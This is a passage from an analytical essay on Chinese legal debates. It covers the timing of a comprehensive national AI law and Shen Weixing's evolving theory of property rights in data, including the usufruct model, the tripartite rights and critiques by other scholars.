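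In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu of Fudan University also favours small, fast steps. According to the article, the wider effects of a new technology may take about ten years to become visible. That seems too long to wait with AI, which has changed enormously since the Interim Measures came out in 2023.

Experts can help draft a comprehensive law and still support this gradual approach. Zhang Linghan, who helped to write the Scholars' Draft, describes China's approach in *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) as a series of quick responses to concrete problems and presents its speed as an advantage. The two positions are consistent if a comprehensive law comes later and builds on the targeted rules.

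Dai Xin, vice dean of law at Peking University, suggested in the Legal Daily interview that the law should mainly provide a framework. It would set out which values and interests everyone in the industry must consider, who makes which decisions, and by what procedures. Such a law could be passed earlier because it would not need to settle every technical detail, but companies and the public would still depend on later rules to know exactly what is required.

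The history of the Personal Information Protection Law gives some support to both sides. According to DigiChina's forum, a team of scholars produced a draft in 2005 at the request of a government office, but the effort stalled for years. By the time the government resumed work in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that the draft was no longer suitable, and little of it is visible in the 2021 statute. An early AI law could become outdated in the same way, but China went 16 years after that first draft without a dedicated statute on personal information.

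### Where Shen stands

Shen and Liu see the same dilemma between legislating too early and too late. Chen (2026) raises the fear of acting too early in the title of an article on AI legislation, *Enactment, Then Obsolescence?* According to Shen and Liu, legislators need to understand a technology's past and present and where it is going. This is especially difficult early on, when developers differ widely in technical ability.

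Shen and Liu see two possible routes. Legislators can design a law early, once the basic uses of AI are clear, and try to predict the technology's risks. Or they can wait and leave the market to find and correct problems through competition. The two do not explicitly choose between these routes. For the near term, they recommend better rules on data, algorithms, platforms and particular uses. This approach falls between the two routes because it imposes binding rules instead of relying on the market, but does not require a comprehensive law.

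This puts the chapter closer to Zhi than to Li on what should come first. But the chapter treats a comprehensive law as a goal that China was still pursuing, so it would be wrong to call Shen an opponent of one. He may also have changed his mind since 2021, now that language models are so capable. Shen wrote the chapter with Liu Yun, so even the cautious reading describes a view they shared.

Shen and Liu expected that China would probably pass a similar law shortly after the EU adopted its AI Act. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, but China still had no comprehensive AI law more than two years later. They were more accurate about local governments, which they thought could experiment before the national legislature acted. In October 2026, *AI立法地方探路*, a report in the state-run magazine Liaowang, described local AI laws as a useful trial for future national rules on AI safety.

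### The official position in 2026

In 2023 China's State Council announced that it would work towards a national AI law, and its 2024 plan again listed a draft AI Law as a preparatory project, according to Geopolitechs (2024). The government may send a preparatory project to the legislature when the draft is ready, so being on the list does not guarantee a bill.

On 11 May 2026 the State Council and the Standing Committee both published new legislative plans. Legal Daily reports that the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply chains and important uses of AI. The Standing Committee was more cautious. It told the responsible bodies to research and draft AI legislation quickly, but said it would schedule a review only if circumstances allowed.

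The legislature's staff had also signalled some caution. In April, Wang Hongyu of the Legislative Affairs Commission published an article on AI legislation. MLex, in *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026), interpreted it as support for a "tailored approach", with new priorities but much continuity with earlier policy.

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, has since repeated the promise of a comprehensive law. At its press conference on 31 July, it said it would speed up the AI Law, according to IT Home (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the agency's department for innovation and high technology, gave more detail. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that the agency wants a "basic, comprehensive" law to provide the main structure of China's AI rules. It also wants separate legislation on data,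 computing power, algorithms and important uses, as well as safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life of an AI system.

The government therefore plans to pursue both approaches at once. This fits Dai's idea of a framework law with detailed rules elsewhere and leaves room for the targeted legislation that Zhi prefers. The planning agency can promote a law, but only the legislature can pass one, and its May plan set no date for a first reading.

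## Shen's theory of property rights in data

Shen has written in much more detail about property rights in data than about an AI law. In three articles since 2020, he has argued that these rights should go both to the people and businesses whose activity generates the data and to the companies that process it. His account of how these rights relate to each other has changed. He started from Chinese land law, and by 2025 he was explaining how data differs from land.

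### Why ownership is hard to settle

Suppose a car sends data on its location, speed and braking to the manufacturer. (The car is an illustration; Shen's own examples include smartwatches and factory machines.) The driver generates the data by driving, the manufacturer records and stores them, and an insurer wants them to set premiums. All three could use the same records at once without leaving less for the others.

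Ji Hailong (2018), in *数据的私法定位与保护*, separates the data file from the information in it. Information is non-rival (one person's use doesn't leave less for others), so Ji sees no need for a general exclusive right over it. But he thinks the maker of a file should own it, partly because of bankruptcy and debt enforcement. If a company that stores someone's files fails, their contract with the company may give them little protection against its other creditors.

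Data also tend to involve several parties with different interests. Wang Liming, a civil lawyer at Renmin University, uses the review site Dianping as an example in *数据何以确权* (2023). The platform has an interest in the reviews as a whole, diners have rights in their personal information, and restaurants supply descriptions and coupons. The algorithm that handles all this may be a trade secret. He reads Article 127 of the Civil Code as only declaring that civil law protects interests in data, without settling these claims.

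### Data usufruct and the land model

In his 2020 article *论数据用益权* ("On Data Usufruct"), Shen proposed that the source of data should own it and the processor should hold a usufruct, the right to use the data and keep the profits. In *数据产权的法律表达* (2023), Liu Wenjie lists this as one of several property models, alongside Cui Guobin's proposal for limited exclusive rights. Cui is now dean of Shen's law school.

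This split is modeled on land rights in China, where the state or a rural collective owns the land and everyone else holds rights to use it. For example, a village collective owns a field, a household has a contractual right to farm it, and the household can let a farming company operate the field without giving up that right. This allowed China to create a market in the use of land without selling the land itself.

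In the car example, Shen's theory makes the driver the owner of the data and gives the manufacturer the usufruct, the right to use the data and keep the profits. The insurer gets its rights from the manufacturer. The manufacturer can therefore trade in the data without buying out every driver, and the drivers remain the owners. It is less clear what ownership is worth to a driver once the manufacturer has the usufruct.

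Wang Liming objects to using the word "ownership" for data. Lawyers developed the concept for physical things, whose owner can normally exclude everyone else, and he thinks that degree of exclusion is wrong for data. He approves of the Twenty Data Measures for avoiding the term.

### Turning the Twenty Data Measures into legal rights

In the Twenty Data Measures, the CCP Central Committee and State Council (2022) described data as a new factor of production, like land or labour. To get data circulating, they divided data property into rights to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to operate data products. Ning Yuan (2023) points out in *从数据生产到数据流通* that this division did not directly settle who holds which right in law.

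Shen (2023), in *Data Property Rights*, tried to fill this gap. He kept the separation of ownership from usufruct and based the three new rights on the usufruct, treating them as the forms it takes at different stages. In the car example, the manufacturer first holds the driving records, then processes them into risk scores, and finally sells the scores to the insurer. The manufacturer has a single usufruct throughout, while the driver keeps ownership.

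Other scholars interpret the same terms as different rights. Shen Chen of Wuhan University (no relation to Shen Weixing is implied by the shared surname) stays close to the land model in *论数据要素产权分置的法律表达* (2025) but starts from the provider of the data. The right to hold data resources is the provider's "mother right", and the processor's right to use them is a "child right" derived from it. The right to operate data products could mean either full rights in the product or the provider's claim to a share of its future income, and Shen Chen would give each its own name.

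Wang Liming had more practical complaints about the wording. He argued that companies can now analyse much raw data directly, so processing is no longer a necessary step before use, and that a right to operate "data products" might leave a company unable to sell data it had not turned into a product. The official glossary of March 2025 largely answers both complaints by shortening the names to rights to hold, use and operate data. In Shen's view, the change also meant that policy had moved from granting separate rights over different kinds of data to dividing up the powers over the same data.

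### Rights over data and rights against persons

Shen's 2025 article starts with who contributed to the data. A data source must actively help produce it. If a company records road traffic, the buildings, vehicles and people it captures are only passive objects of observation, so Shen does not count them as data sources. A filmed pedestrian may therefore have rights under personal information law but no property rights in the footage. A processor must decide for itself why and how to process the data, so a contractor that only follows instructions does not qualify. Shen also excludes public bodies that collect data to perform their official duties, because public law governs that relationship.

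He then distinguishes rights over data, which work against outsiders in general, from rights against persons, which let a source demand something from a processor:

| Right | Holder | What it allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right over data | Source | Hold, use, profit from and dispose of the data | Covers content the source created and records of its activity, but not products that processors derive from them |
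| Access | Source | Demand a copy from the processor | Covers the same data |
| Copying and transfer | Source | Have a machine-readable copy sent to someone else | Covers the same data, with more restrictions than access, for example to protect trade secrets |
| Holding | Processor | Store, secure and control the data | Does not allow use for the processor's own business |
| Use | Processor | Analyse the data internally and build products or services from them | The data themselves may not leave the processor |
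| Operation | Processor | License or sell the data themselves | Exclusive deals need the consent of the other holders; privacy, trade secrets and other earlier rights may restrict it |

A processor need not have all three rights. An ordinary licensee, for instance, can hold and use data but not operate them. This departs from the basic principle that property law recognizes only a short, fixed list of rights, so that buyers and outsiders know what they are dealing with. Shen argues that rights in data need less bundling because one holder's unusual arrangements affect only its own copy. Liu Wenjie prefers a single general right that belongs first to the producer of the data, from which others can derive narrower rights. He considers control over access the most important part of that right.

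When two people claim the same thing, property law usually excludes one of them or ranks their claims. Shen adds "parallel holding", in which several parties have rights in the same data and cannot exclude one another. He borrows from Article 861 of the Civil Code, which covers technical secrets developed jointly or on commission. Unless the parties agree otherwise, each may use the secret, license it non-exclusively and keep the income. Neither may transfer the rights or grant an exclusive licence without the other side's consent.

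Shen also sets out duties for both data sources and processors. Processors must help sources get complete and accurate copies of the data in common formats, keep the data safe, and not use tools such as profiling to extend their power over users. Sources and processors must not undermine one another's interests in data they produced together. In particular, they may not pass such data to a processor's direct competitor without a good reason or an agreement.

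The driver in the car example now has much clearer rights. She can demand her braking records, or have them sent to an insurer that offers careful drivers a discount. The manufacturer can use the same records to improve its brakes and can license them to several insurers. It doesn't owe her a share of the income from its risk scores, because they are a derived product. But if it wants to give one insurer exclusive rights to the raw records of a million cars, it seems to need every driver's consent. In practice it would probably get that consent through its standard terms, which few drivers read.

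The duty not to help competitors creates a more serious problem because it can conflict with the right to transfer data. Shen supports that right because it stops companies from locking users in, but the most useful recipient is often a competitor. He compares the duty to an exception in the EU's Data Act, but that exception is narrower. It lets a company refuse to share trade secrets if objective evidence shows that disclosure would very probably cause serious economic loss. Shen's duty has no such threshold, and he does not say what counts as a good reason.

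### How far the land analogy holds

*论作为法律关系的数据持有*, an article on data holding, describes each holder as controlling a particular copy, with sharing creating new copies under new holders. A driver can keep her copy of the data when the car manufacturer licenses its own to an insurer. When the licence expires, the insurer may still have the records, and the manufacturer has to rely on a promise to delete them. By contrast, a household that lets a company farm its field gives up the use of the field and gets it back when the contract ends.

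Shen acknowledges part of this difference in 2025. He writes that land rights derive vertically from one holder to the next, while data rights are powers that lie side by side. He still cites his usufruct article for the idea that a source's right can come close to ownership. But the manufacturer's rights now rest largely on its own contribution, whereas a usufruct would derive from the driver's ownership. The driver's near-ownership is also much weaker than ownership of a field, because it cannot keep the manufacturer out. The 2025 version suits data better than the earlier ones, but it keeps little of the land model beyond the idea that people can trade the use of something without trading its ownership.

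Shen accepts that copying data does not remove every conflict, because the commercial advantage from data remains scarce even when the data are plentiful. If two insurers have the same driving records, neither can use them to outbid the other. He therefore puts the strictest limits on the right to operate data.

### Whether sources need property

Wang Liming would give property rights in data only to processors. The sources of the data would keep the rights they already have, such as privacy, copyright and contractual claims, and these would generally take priority over the processor's property rights. He calls this a two-layer structure of interests.

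Wang Liming's main argument against giving users property rights in data is that companies do the labour. They spend money and effort turning information into usable data, while users generate it automatically in their daily lives. A single user's records are also worth little, because the value lies in the collection, and nobody could calculate each user's share. If millions of users had property claims, companies would struggle to use the data at all. Personal information law already lets people claim damages, so he sees no need to add property rights.

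Shen replies that other scholars with similar views belittle the source's rights. He argues that a right to demand a copy must rest on an underlying right in the data, just as an owner can demand a stolen bicycle back because it is hers. He also thinks they confuse having the data with having a right to them. He limits the source's property to raw data and data that need little further work, so companies would not owe millions of people a share of every product.

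The point about possession is sound, since an owner who leaves a bicycle at a repair shop still owns it. The argument about underlying rights is weaker. Chinese law already lets people demand copies of their personal information, and Shen treats this as a personality right, which protects the person, rather than a property right.

The two theories differ most over data that are not personal. In Shen's example, a factory buys a machine and lets the supplier collect its operating data remotely. Shen would give the factory property in the raw records. Wang Liming would rely mainly on the contract, which courts should read as letting the factory see, copy and correct its data. Courts can also correct unfair terms. Under Wang's theory, a factory that also runs its own data system would count as a processor and have property too. Otherwise it generally could not demand that the supplier move its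 data elsewhere. Shen would allow this unless the new recipient competes with the supplier, which may well be the case when a factory wants to change suppliers.

### Use rights without ownership, and rules on conduct

Other scholars would base the system on use rather than ownership. *论数据治理的使用权范式*, an article on use rights, warns that strong ownership could lead to an "anticommons", in which so many people can block a resource that nobody can use it. It also warns that separate rights for each stage or setting would fragment the law, a criticism that applies to Shen's 2023 scheme. Ran Gaoran (2026), in *财产制度的演化与博弈*, also favors flexible use rights for everyone with a stake in the data over exclusive rights for one owner. Shen shares the worry about an anticommons, and parallel holding brings him close to this position, but he still insists that sources have property rights, which he thinks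 give their claims a stronger basis.

Ding Xiaodong (2023), in *数据公平利用的法理反思与制度重构*, goes further and doubts that property rights help to resolve disputes about data, because data gain value in combination, their meaning depends on context, and many people's interests mix in the same dataset. Ding would instead regulate what companies do with data. Businesses would mostly rely on markets and fair competition, while merchants on a platform would get limited access to public data that the platform controls. In the car example, a court would ask whether the manufacturer treated the driver and the insurer fairly, without having to decide who owns the data.

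Xiong Bingwan and He Juan (2023) give the most detailed defence of property in *数据确权*. They argue that data can be property even though they change constantly, since Chinese law already lets a business mortgage a changing stock of goods. They also argue that owners often have no reason to block access, as opponents expect them to, and report that the map services Amap and Baidu Maps have copied data from each other without demanding payment. They concede in a footnote, however, that most competitors prefer to keep each other out. Their better argument is that property rights would make the law more predictable. If courts instead decide case by case what is unfair, companies will take data first and find out later whether they had to pay.

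Shen's own theory leaves some of this uncertainty in place. He accepts that rules on conduct matter more when property rights are less exclusive, and he applies such a rule to scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. Scrapers could use public data internally, including to train AI models, but could not run substantially the same business as the company they took the data from. Courts would still have to decide what counts as substantially the same business. Shen is also inconsistent about whether scrapers may trade the data. In one passage he allows it if they do not compete with the original company, but in another he limits them to internal or non-commercial use.

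### What China had adopted by late 2026

As of early December 2026, no national statute set out property rights in data. Zhang Anyi (2026), in *企业数据权独立成权的逻辑证成与制度设计*, attributes the lack of progress on company data rights to continuing disagreement among scholars and courts about what kind of right this is and how to protect it. The most specific national rule is in the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which since October 2025 has forbidden businesses to obtain or use another business's lawfully held data by fraud, by coercion or by getting around technical protection. Because this rule regulates conduct, it is closer to Ding's approach than to Shen's.

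Official policy is closer to Shen's theory, but only in part. The Measures and the glossary adopt the tripartite allocation. The Measures also recognise a source's interest in obtaining or transferring data that it helped to generate, but they do not clearly give sources property rights. Shen finds support for such rights in the phrase "helped to generate", while Wang Liming bases his two-layer structure on the same document. The usufruct article came out two years before the Measures and could have influenced them, but no available evidence shows that it did.

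Local governments and courts have moved ahead of the legislature. Shanghai's data regulations of 2021 protect property interests that arise from processing data. In the factory-price case, a Shanghai court gave the source of the data the right to hold data resources. Shen thinks this right is too narrow to cover everything a source should have.

Companies can also register their data. *Data as Intellectual Property*, a summary on the website China IPR, describes three parallel registration systems, run by the intellectual property office, the National Data Administration and the Ministry of Finance. Registrations are growing rapidly, but courts treat the intellectual property certificates only as preliminary evidence in unfair competition cases.
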